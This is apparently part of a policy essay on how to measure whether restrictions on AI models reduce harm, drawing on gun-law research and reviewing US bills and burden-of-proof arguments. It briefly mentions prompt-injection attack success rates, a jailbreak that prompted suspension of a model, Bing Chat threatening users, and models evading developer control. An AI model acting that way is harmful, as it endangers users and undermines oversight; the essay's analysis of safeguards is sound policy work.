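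| Safeguards against biological weapons | No AI-assisted mass-casualty attack on record | Trials of people with and without a model | Open-weight models, biological tools | No clear gain for novices in 2025, better plans with newer models; effect on attacks unknown |

Deepfakes, which outsiders can count, are the only AI case in which anyone has measured misuse against a comparison group.

The gun studies found the clearest benefits in suicide prevention, where many people did not switch to another method. They found the least benefit from rifle restrictions, where a legal near-copy was on sale within months. Most of the AI restrictions look more like the rifle restrictions.

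### Where guns and AI differ

A restriction on an open-weight model is weaker than a gun ban, because a government can buy a rifle and melt it down but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. A restriction can be stronger than a gun ban if the model stays on its developer's servers. Australia had to collect its banned guns owner by owner, while Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every user, and users had no copies to keep using. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes developers' ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones.

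AI restrictions also have less time to work. A rifle sold in 1996 worked just as well in 2006, so researchers could wait ten years for data to accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. A restriction on a leading model may therefore have only months to prevent harm before open-weight models catch up, and researchers would have only those months to measure its effect.

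On the other hand, developers change their rules more often than legislatures do, so researchers have more changes to study. Those changes are useful only if they are far enough apart for researchers to separate their effects, as Murphy and Morral point out for gun laws.

AI use is easier to record than gun use because a developer can log every request to a model it hosts, including the ones it refuses, while a gunmaker doesn't know when someone fires its guns. However, the AI company owns those logs, whereas anyone can study gun deaths from official statistics. The United Nations panel also notes that developers have no common standard for analysing how people use their models while protecting privacy.

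AI models are general tools, so a restriction can affect a very large number of legitimate users. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of a model's ten million weekly users, and each loses half an hour. Together they lose 5,000 hours a week, but hardly any of them would complain. Gun owners know exactly what a ban takes from them and can organise against it, so the burden of an AI restriction is easier to overlook. But an AI restriction can also be narrower, because a model can refuse to help with a virus and still help with a tax return, while any gun that can fire at a target can also fire at a person.

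### What official reviews have found

International reviews have found little evidence of how well AI safeguards work in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* lists among its evidence gaps "the extent to which these risks can be mitigated in real-world contexts". The report does include some test results. For example, developers report falling success rates for prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material a model reads, but these attacks still often succeed within ten attempts. Such tests measure how well a safeguard resists testers, so they can't establish how much harm it prevents.

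According to the review, the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's transparency law, SB 53, were also too recent to assess. The review covers evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't cover any of the hacking restrictions described above.

The United Nations panel, reporting in July 2026 after the suspension of Fable 5, counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary company commitments. It found that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". Some have no way to measure anything, and others measure only inputs. The panel warned that governance could become symbolic without effective measurement.

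Companies are adding controls faster than anyone is evaluating them. The *Second update to the 2025 International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with a published framework for managing the risks of their most advanced models more than doubled in 2025. Three leading developers strengthened their safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* found no standard outside audit of whether companies follow their frameworks.

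### A scale for outcomes

RAND's five levels can be adapted to AI access controls. The version below is a new proposal, and RAND had no part in it.

A qualifying study needs a comparison group and data from before and after the restriction, as under RAND's rules. It must also state the smallest effect it had a good chance of detecting. RAND doesn't require that figure, but without it, readers can't tell whether a study found no effect because the restriction didn't work or because the study was too small.

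| Grade | Rule |
|---|---|
| No studies | No qualifying study has measured the outcome |
| Inconclusive | Equally good studies disagree, or no study without serious flaws found a significant effect |
| Limited | One study without serious flaws found a significant effect, and no equally good study contradicts it |
| Moderate | Two or more such studies agree, and they cover different suppliers or different periods |
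| Supportive | Three or more such studies agree, using at least two sources of data, one of them outside the supplier's control; or a randomised rollout found the effect and an outside team reproduced the analysis |

The top grade requires outside data because if three studies all used one company's logs, any fault in its misuse detector would affect all of them. Each grade also expires after a year, or sooner if the restriction or its closest substitute changes substantially. A finding about a 2025 image generator may not apply to its successor, whereas legislators can still learn from a finding about Connecticut's 1995 law.

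Each grade applies to one restriction and one outcome. Fewer hacking requests to a model and fewer computer break-ins need separate grades, and so does any harm the restriction causes. Combining a company's controls into a single safety score would repeat the mistakes of the gun-law indices.

A study must test for switching to earn a grade for total harm, and finding "no significant switching" isn't enough. Suppose misuse of the restricted product falls by 100 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 140. Misuse of other products rises by 30, with an interval from a fall of 50 to a rise of 110. A researcher who ignored that rise because it isn't statistically significant would report 100 cases prevented. But if the errors in the two estimates are independent, total misuse falls by an estimated 70 cases, with an interval from a fall of 159 to a rise of 19, so the study hasn't shown that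 total harm fell.

### A separate grade for rare harms

Some harms are too rare for any study of outcomes to show whether a restriction reduces them. By the formula used for the Fable 5 suspension, a study can detect even a halving of harmful events only if about 47 would be expected without the restriction. If fewer than around 50 events are expected in the comparison group, evaluators should instead grade the chain of conditions between the restriction and the harm.

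The four conditions for biological safeguards can also apply to other rare harms: the model would help an attacker, the restriction blocks that help, the attacker can't get equal help elsewhere, and later controls would not have stopped the attack.

| Chain grade | Rule |
|---|---|
| Broken | A sound test shows that at least one condition is false |
| Incomplete | No sound test shows that a condition is false, but at least one condition lacks a sound test on current models |
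| Complete | Sound tests on current models support all four conditions, and someone outside the developer has checked each test |

The grade depends on the condition with the weakest evidence because good evidence for the other three can't make up for a lack of it. Suppose three conditions each hold in 80% of attempts, independently of one another, and nobody has tested the fourth. The restriction could then change the outcome in anywhere from 0% to 51% of attempts.

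Even a complete chain would not justify an outcome grade, because nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack. The tests also go out of date, so a developer would have to keep testing after release, for example by paying people who find jailbreaks, as AISI suggests.

### Grades for the AI cases

No qualifying study has measured the effect of any of the AI restrictions on total harm, so the table gives each restriction's grade for the closest outcome studied.

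| Restriction | Outcome grade | Chain grade |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of MrDeepFakes | Inconclusive, for posts on other sites | Not needed |
| Civitai's ban on real people | No studies | Not needed |
| Limits on Grok's images | No studies | Not needed |
| Withholding Mythos Preview | No studies | Incomplete at first, then broken |
| Suspending Fable 5 | No studies | Broken for the reported jailbreak, otherwise incomplete |
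| OpenAI's Trusted Access | No studies | Incomplete |
| Biological safeguards | No studies | Incomplete |

The MrDeepFakes grade is the most debatable. Posting increased significantly, in the statistical sense, on two of the three sites. On p-values alone, this could count as limited evidence that the closure and the new law increased posting there. But one increase started early and the other may be due to relabelling. These are serious flaws, though another rater might reasonably be more lenient.

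Mythos Preview stopped meeting the condition that no substitute be available within months, when other models matched it. For the period before that, the main gap in the evidence is the lack of figures on unauthorised use.

The suspension of Fable 5 fails the same condition for the reported jailbreak, because other models could already do what the jailbreak allowed. The published tests are not enough to determine whether a wider jailbreak existed.

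OpenAI has published no test of whether people using false identities can pass its Trusted Access check. Trial applications could test this, but they wouldn't measure how many attackers could carry out their attacks with another model.

The evidence on biological safeguards is uneven. Most DNA suppliers filled the test orders, which supports the fourth condition, but whether the model helps depends on the user and the model's age. The largest gap is in the evidence on substitution, because none of the trials described above gave one group the best open-weight model.

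By comparison, RAND finds limited evidence that handgun licences reduce homicide. That rating covers homicides by any weapon, so it accounts for killers who switched from guns to another method.

### A petition site as a model

Change.org's staggered release of an AI writing tool provides a good model for studying access to AI. The tool, added in 2023, drafts a petition from a short description. All users in the United States, Britain and Canada had it from 2 October, and Australian users got it 11 weeks later. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues used this delay to measure the tool's effects in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2026).

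Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions and registered their main analysis in advance. They compared the change in the three countries with the change in Australia. In the 65 weeks before the company began testing the tool, the trends in petition style and success had run parallel, as difference-in-differences requires. Access to the tool had these estimated effects:

| Outcome | Change | 95% confidence interval |
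|---|---|---|
| Median length | +54 words (49%) | +47 to +60 |
| Average similarity between petitions | +0.056 (23%) | +0.049 to +0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | −2.5 percentage points | −6.4 to +1.3 |

Independent raters also found that petitions produced with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive, but the study found no sign that more of them attracted comments or signatures. The tool would have looked like a success if judged by the quality of its text. A developer who judges a safeguard by how many requests it blocks could make a similar mistake.

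The researchers could not reliably tell which petitions people had written with AI, so they measured the effect of having access to the built-in tool, whether or not people used it. Users in all four countries could already get help from a general chatbot, so the estimate measures what the tool added to the help already available. A regulator likewise needs to estimate how much difference a restriction makes when users can still turn to everything else.

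The comparison's weak point is that only one country lacked the tool. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, in the second week of the comparison, which could easily have affected petitions. Corpus and colleagues got consistent results from a synthetic control that added New Zealand and India. This is reassuring, although New Zealand held a general election on the same day as the referendum.

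The study also shows that a large sample doesn't guarantee precision. It covered 42,111 petitions from the 11 weeks, but the confidence interval for comments is almost eight percentage points wide. Only about 35% of petitions get a comment, so the study could have missed a change of about 3.5 percentage points, a tenth of that share.

For 26 weeks before the full launch, Change.org gave the tool to only some users. The researchers had to leave out all 82,504 petitions from that period because they did not know who had access. If the company had assigned access at random and shared the list of users who had it, the study could have been a randomised experiment. AI developers should keep such lists whenever they test a new safeguard on part of their traffic.

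### A plan for measuring a restriction

Suppose an AI developer wants to require an identity check before its model will help with advanced hacking. The developer should start recording misuse several months before the check begins, using a fixed definition. If it improves its misuse detector during the study, it should keep the old one running too. Otherwise, the additional cases the new detector finds will look like a rise in misuse.

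The developer could then divide its customers into two groups by region, randomly choose which group gets the check first, and introduce it for the other group eight weeks later. If the developer normally finds 40 cases of misuse a week, split evenly between the groups, each group would have about 160 cases in eight weeks without the check. That is just enough to detect a 30% fall, if the cases are independent and the groups are otherwise alike. The developer should not change any other safeguard during those eight weeks.

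The developer should assign customers to regions by billing country instead of internet address, because a VPN can change the address. It also has to distinguish the user's location from the victim's. A hacker in one region can attack a hospital in another, so a regional rollout can measure misuse by the people who face the check, but not the number of break-ins in their region. Deepfakes are easier to study this way when the victim is a classmate or coworker, who probably lives in the same region as the person who made the image.

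If the developer can't stagger the change, an eligibility cut-off may provide a comparison, as long as the developer records every applicant's score. Either way, the developer should track outcomes the check shouldn't affect, such as requests for translation. If those fall as much as hacking requests do, customers are probably leaving for some reason other than the check. The study that built a synthetic Australia used road deaths for the same purpose.

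Testing for switching would require suppliers to share weekly counts of misuse under common definitions, preferably through an independent body. Some incident reporting already exists. The United Nations panel mentions databases at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Providers of high-risk systems in the European Union will also have to report serious incidents. None of these records would capture private use of an open-weight model. Public download counts could give a rough indication of that use, though most downloads are innocent.

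The developer should measure lost legitimate use just as carefully. Reviewers who don't know which customers faced the check could judge how many requests in a random sample of blocked ones were harmless. Refused applicants could report whether they found another tool and how much time they lost. Some people will never apply, so the developer should also survey ordinary customers who do security work.

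Before the rollout, the developer should publish the main outcome, the dates, the method of analysis and the smallest effect that would matter. It can test the method on its old logs with invented restrictions, as gun researchers did with invented laws. If the method finds an effect in much more than 5% of these tests, it needs fixing.

A model that predicts each period's harm from the previous period's would be a sensible first choice. This kind of model performed best in the simulation of gun laws and in one of opioid policies, and *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model* suggests its advantages may extend to other outcomes. Nobody has shown that they extend to weekly counts of AI misuse, which is another reason to test the method before using it.

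Checking a result with a second method is useful, but it does not replace a study with new data. Nine of the 17 gun studies reviewed in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* combined synthetic control with another approach, and the results broadly agreed.

### Is it ethical to vary access?

Many people would object to this plan on principle. If a developer believes that a check protects the public, it seems wrong to delay the check for half of its customers just to measure the effect. Unlike patients in a drug trial, the people whom a hacker or a deepfake maker harms have not consented to the risk.

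In the example, if the check prevents 30% of misuse, delaying it for eight weeks in half of the regions allows about 48 cases that it would have stopped. That may be acceptable if most of them are clumsy attempts that fail and the result leads to better rules for years afterwards, but not if any one of them could shut down a hospital.

Much of the objection no longer applies when a developer is loosening a restriction. If it plans to give more people access anyway, it can choose the order at random, and nobody gets access sooner than they could have under the original plan. Developers already release models in stages. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, at the US government's request, and released it to the public on 9 July. Anthropic also expanded its Glasswing programme in stages. Choosing some of the later partners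 at random would have taken little extra effort and created a fair comparison group.

If reviewers can't say whether an applicant who scores 59 is safer than one who scores 61, they could also treat applicants between 55 and 65 as borderline and admit half of them at random. As far as they can tell, this should expose the public to no more risk than admitting everyone above 60, provided that applicants are spread evenly across the range.

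These designs need an outside ethics board and a rule for stopping early if misuse rises. Cornell University's review office decided that the main petition study did not count as research on human subjects because it analysed petitions that were already public. A study that changes who can use a hacking tool should face much closer scrutiny because it puts strangers at risk.

The objection is right for the most dangerous capabilities. No developer should delay a safeguard against biological weapons, or admit borderline applicants at random, to create a comparison group. Such a study would also have far too few attacks to learn from. Researchers can instead test the chain of conditions, and developers can still stagger changes that affect only harmless work. When Anthropic stopped sending most biology questions to a weaker model in August 2026, it could have made the change for some universities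 a month before others and measured how much the earlier rule had hindered their work.

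## Who should have to prove that a restriction works

Developers and governments already restrict AI models without studies showing that the restrictions reduce harm. Some researchers and investors want strong evidence before governments impose costly rules. Others think that requiring evidence first can stop anyone from collecting it.

### The case for waiting

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. In December 2024 Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked governments to keep their existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote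 both and argue against them.

The best argument for waiting is that a restriction burdens legitimate users from the first day, while its benefit is only a forecast. Gun research gives good reason to distrust such forecasts. Congress banned some rifles in 1994, and manufacturers were soon selling legal versions that did the same job. Marginal risk is also the right measure, because blocking one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from another. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to act while they wait, through testing, incident reporting, research on marginal risk, and a plan that sets out in advance which policies would suit which conditions.

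Similar arguments have affected legislation. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science".

A high standard of evidence suits harms that are common enough to count. For an AI-assisted biological attack, no study of outcomes could meet that standard for centuries, so a government that insisted on it would never act, however great the danger. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. Even if each launch had a 28% chance of disaster, nine in a row would be safe about 5% of the time.

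The choice of baseline also matters. Casado compares AI with existing computer systems, which now include last year's AI models. Suppose a government acts only when a new model makes attackers at least 50% more successful than the best existing model does, and each new model makes them 20% more successful than the one before. No release triggers the rule, but after ten releases attackers are about six times as successful as they were at the start.

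### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues reply that requiring strong evidence before regulating can block rules that would produce that evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a required nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which cost little and help regulators find out what is happening. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registering advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, and protection for whistleblowers.

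Without such rules, companies decide what outsiders learn. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, which produced threats against some users in 2023. Microsoft never published a report on the causes.

They also compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. They note that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had industry ties that the article did not disclose. A later note said that several had unlisted affiliations. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

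Most access restrictions are substantive, so by Casper and colleagues' own account, thin evidence may be a good reason to postpone a licensing law. The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both want testing and incident reports, and they differ mainly over whether governments should force companies to provide them. Casper and colleagues have the better argument here, because developers hold the logs that a study of misuse would need. Waiting doesn't produce evidence by itself, as American gun researchers learned during two decades without federal funding.

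Some of these rules now exist. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for advanced models. But none of Casper and colleagues' 15 goals calls for a comparison group or a count of people who switched to another supplier, so even if all 15 were met, regulators could learn a great deal about how a restriction operates without learning whether it reduces harm.

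### Buying time to adapt

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, sees a restriction as a way to gain time. In a 2025 essay she argued that nobody can keep an AI capability from spreading forever, because it gets cheaper to reproduce once one developer has reached it. Trying to do so would take ever more intrusive control over computers and the people who use them. But there is a delay between when a leading developer first reaches a capability and when almost anyone can have it. Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer, and she wants society to use it to prepare.

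Her argument fits the hacking cases, where other developers matched Anthropic's restricted model within weeks or months. It also means researchers can judge a restriction without counting attacks, by measuring how much defenders repaired before other developers caught up. By that measure, the results in open-source software were poor, because maintainers had patched only a small share of the reported flaws.

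The argument is weaker where people can't adapt quickly. New vaccines can take years to develop, and a software patch can't protect a student whose classmate has made a deepfake of her. A five-month buffer may still spare people five months of harm, but they will be just as exposed when it ends.

### What the American orders and bills ask for

The law determines who has to prove what. If a developer needs permission to release a model, the developer must first make the case for release, and any doubt keeps the model off the market. Otherwise, someone else has to make the case for stopping the release.

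President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners get the model. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence, but NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that it builds the benchmark a mandatory system would need.

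The voluntary system soon worked much like a licence. In June, after the government had suspended Fable 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted. OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished a framework for covered models in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

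In a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress from both parties had already asked the Commerce Department which "evidentiary thresholds" it applied in June. Keeping a standard secret can be useful if the tests would teach attackers something, but it also prevents developers from knowing what evidence would satisfy the standard and outsiders from checking whether officials applied it consistently.

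According to Hashim and colleagues, the three main bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act puts the heaviest burden on developers, who would need approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cites Congress's failure to regulate social media as a reason not to wait.

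Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer could release a model unless the government stepped in. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, contains a test of marginal risk that excludes the risk from information people can find in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). Because other models don't count, the baseline doesn't shift as AI improves, and a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives the same one. But the government could restrict a model even when an equally good substitute makes the restriction pointless.

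The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, splits the burden of proof between developers and the government. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and a model would have to meet government standards before its developer could use or release it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Representative Celeste Maloy says developers should be able to show "they've done their homework". In an emergency, the government could stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months, by which time open-weight models could catch up with today's best closed ones.

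Anthropic's draft bill puts the heaviest burden on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

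A court hearing would at least force officials to give reasons, which Anthropic says they did not do in June. But requiring proof that harm is "imminent" works poorly for rare harms. If a model led to one extra biological attack every ten years, and each attack killed 10,000 people, the attacks would kill an average of 1,000 people a year, but the government might be unable to show that any of them was imminent.

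| Measure | Who must show what | What evidence it would collect |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The National Security Agency decides whether a model passes a hacking threshold; developers take part voluntarily | Classified capability tests |
| Federal framework of August 2026 | Not public | Not public |
| MONITOR Act | The developer must win approval before release | Independent tests of models |
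| FRONTIER Act | The government must act to stop a model | Independent tests of models, incident reports |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer must meet government standards; the government must identify a serious and immediate danger to use emergency powers | Government tests of models, incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Periodic tests by evaluators whom developers may pay |

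The order does not require anyone to measure later whether early government access reduces harm, and the published accounts of the bills mention no such requirement. These measures are about proving that a model is dangerous or safe. Even if a model is dangerous, restricting it may not reduce harm, because attackers may be able to get equal help elsewhere. A developer could pass or fail every test in the table without showing whether holding its model back would prevent an attack.

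Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers to rely on lawsuits, which leave the burden of proof with victims. Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, quotes him calling liability the "best way to guarantee safety". Former president Barack Obama answered that this is "not how we treat airlines or drug companies". Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without anyone having to predict the harm. But a hospital that sued after being hacked would have to show which model the hacker used, and it may not be able to tell from its own records.

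### A break-even rule

A government can have good reason to act well before it has proof. A simple rule is to restrict if

p × B > C

where p is the chance that the restriction works, B is the harm it avoids if it does, and C is its cost. If B is 100 and C is 10, the restriction is worthwhile when p is above 10%. A court that insisted on a restriction being more likely than not to work would reject many worthwhile ones.

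B has to be the harm that a restriction still prevents after people switch to substitutes, and C has to include everything legitimate users lose. The Trump administration's main objection to regulation is that it would help China overtake American developers, which is a claim about C. If that danger raised C from 10 to 40, the threshold would rise to 40%.

The rule also applies when a study finds no significant effect. Suppose officials thought before such a study that a restriction had a 30% chance of working. If the study had 27% power and a 3% false positive rate, about what the best method achieved for gun laws in 15 states, the chance falls only to 24%, and they should keep the restriction. If the study had 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the chance falls to 8%, and they should lift the restriction.

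People who favour waiting can fairly object that someone has to supply these numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, say there is no past data to calibrate predictions about the most advanced AI. If an official raises the estimate of B from 100 to 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and almost any restriction passes.

A restriction can also do harm, for example by sending users to an unmonitored model. If it has a 5% chance of causing 100 units of extra harm, the threshold in the first example rises from 10% to 15%. An official who multiplies a guess about the risk of catastrophe by a guess about whether the restriction will work should therefore publish both guesses and show how much each would have to change to alter the decision.

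### Which mistakes can be undone

The simple rule treats the decision as final, but only publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A developer that withholds them can still publish them later. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls for "radical efforts to preserve optionality", at least if transformative AI is possible.

We can quantify this by extending the example over five years. The restriction imposes a burden of 2 units a year and, if it works, prevents 20 units of harm a year. Research during the first year will show whether it works.

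If the developer publishes the weights now, it can't restrict them later. If it withholds them for a year and the restriction works, it can keep the restriction for all five years and gain 90 (100 minus 10). If the restriction doesn't work, the developer lifts it and has lost 2. Withholding is worthwhile when 90p is more than 2(1 − p), so the threshold for p falls from 10% to about 2%.

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can release it first and restrict it a year later. Restricting from the start then saves only the first year's expected harm, 20p, for an extra cost of 2, so the threshold is again 10%. Thin evidence is therefore a much better reason to delay publishing weights than to delay opening a hosted model to the public, unless one bad year would bring a catastrophe that switching off the model couldn't undo, such as a pandemic it helped to start.

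The 2% figure assumes that someone does the research. If nobody learns anything in the first year, the developer faces the same choice a year later, having lost 2 to the delay. The figure also assumes that no one else publishes an equally capable model. If a competitor will do so in six months, withholding the weights can prevent only about six months of harm.

### Rules with an expiry date

A possible compromise is to combine an expiry date with a mandatory evaluation. A government could restrict a capability on thin evidence, but the restriction would lapse unless someone showed good reason to renew it. Supporters would get time to collect evidence, and opponents would know that supporters would eventually bear the burden of proof.

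Congress wrote the 1994 assault weapons ban to expire after ten years and told the attorney general to report on its effects within 30 months. The first evaluation came too early to settle much, and evaluators still had no clear answer when Congress let the ban lapse in 2004.

The usual objection is that temporary rules tend to become permanent. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to last ten years, and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft that would extend the act through fiscal 2035. Legislators may renew a rule because it works, but the tendency to renew still weakens the argument for acting early. In the five-year example, an even chance that a useless restriction survives the whole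 period raises the expected loss from trying it from 2 to 6, and the threshold from about 2% to about 6%. If useless restrictions always survive, the threshold is back at 10%.

Automatic expiry can also reward people for withholding evidence or failing to gather it. A developer that wants a rule to end has little reason to share data that might justify keeping it, and an agency that wants to keep a rule has little reason to study it if renewal is routine. Courts often separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade, and AI laws could do the same. Developers would have to supply their records of misuse and refusals, whether or not those records supported renewal, and the government would have to persuade legislators to renew the restriction.

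Most plans for mandatory evaluation cover AI models rather than the rules that restrict access to them. A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Consumer Reports asked the Senate in September to require independent audits of AI models (ARI, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Legislators could have the same auditors collect data on the rules, such as how many legitimate users a safeguard blocks and how soon an equally capable model becomes available.

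State laws could provide comparison groups, as they do in gun research, and none of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. But a developer may apply the strictest state's rule nationwide, which would leave researchers with no unrestricted state for comparison.

The evidence required from supporters at renewal should depend on the harm. For deepfakes, legislators could reasonably ask for a fall in the number of victims. For biological weapons, they would have to accept tests of the steps between a model and an attack, like those in the evidence scale above. If supporters had to show a fall in attacks, every safeguard would expire on schedule whether or not it worked. The ten years that Congress allowed for rifles is far too long for AI. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, a review after 12 months may be too late for the model that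 prompted the rule. The law should therefore also require a review whenever a comparable model becomes free to download.
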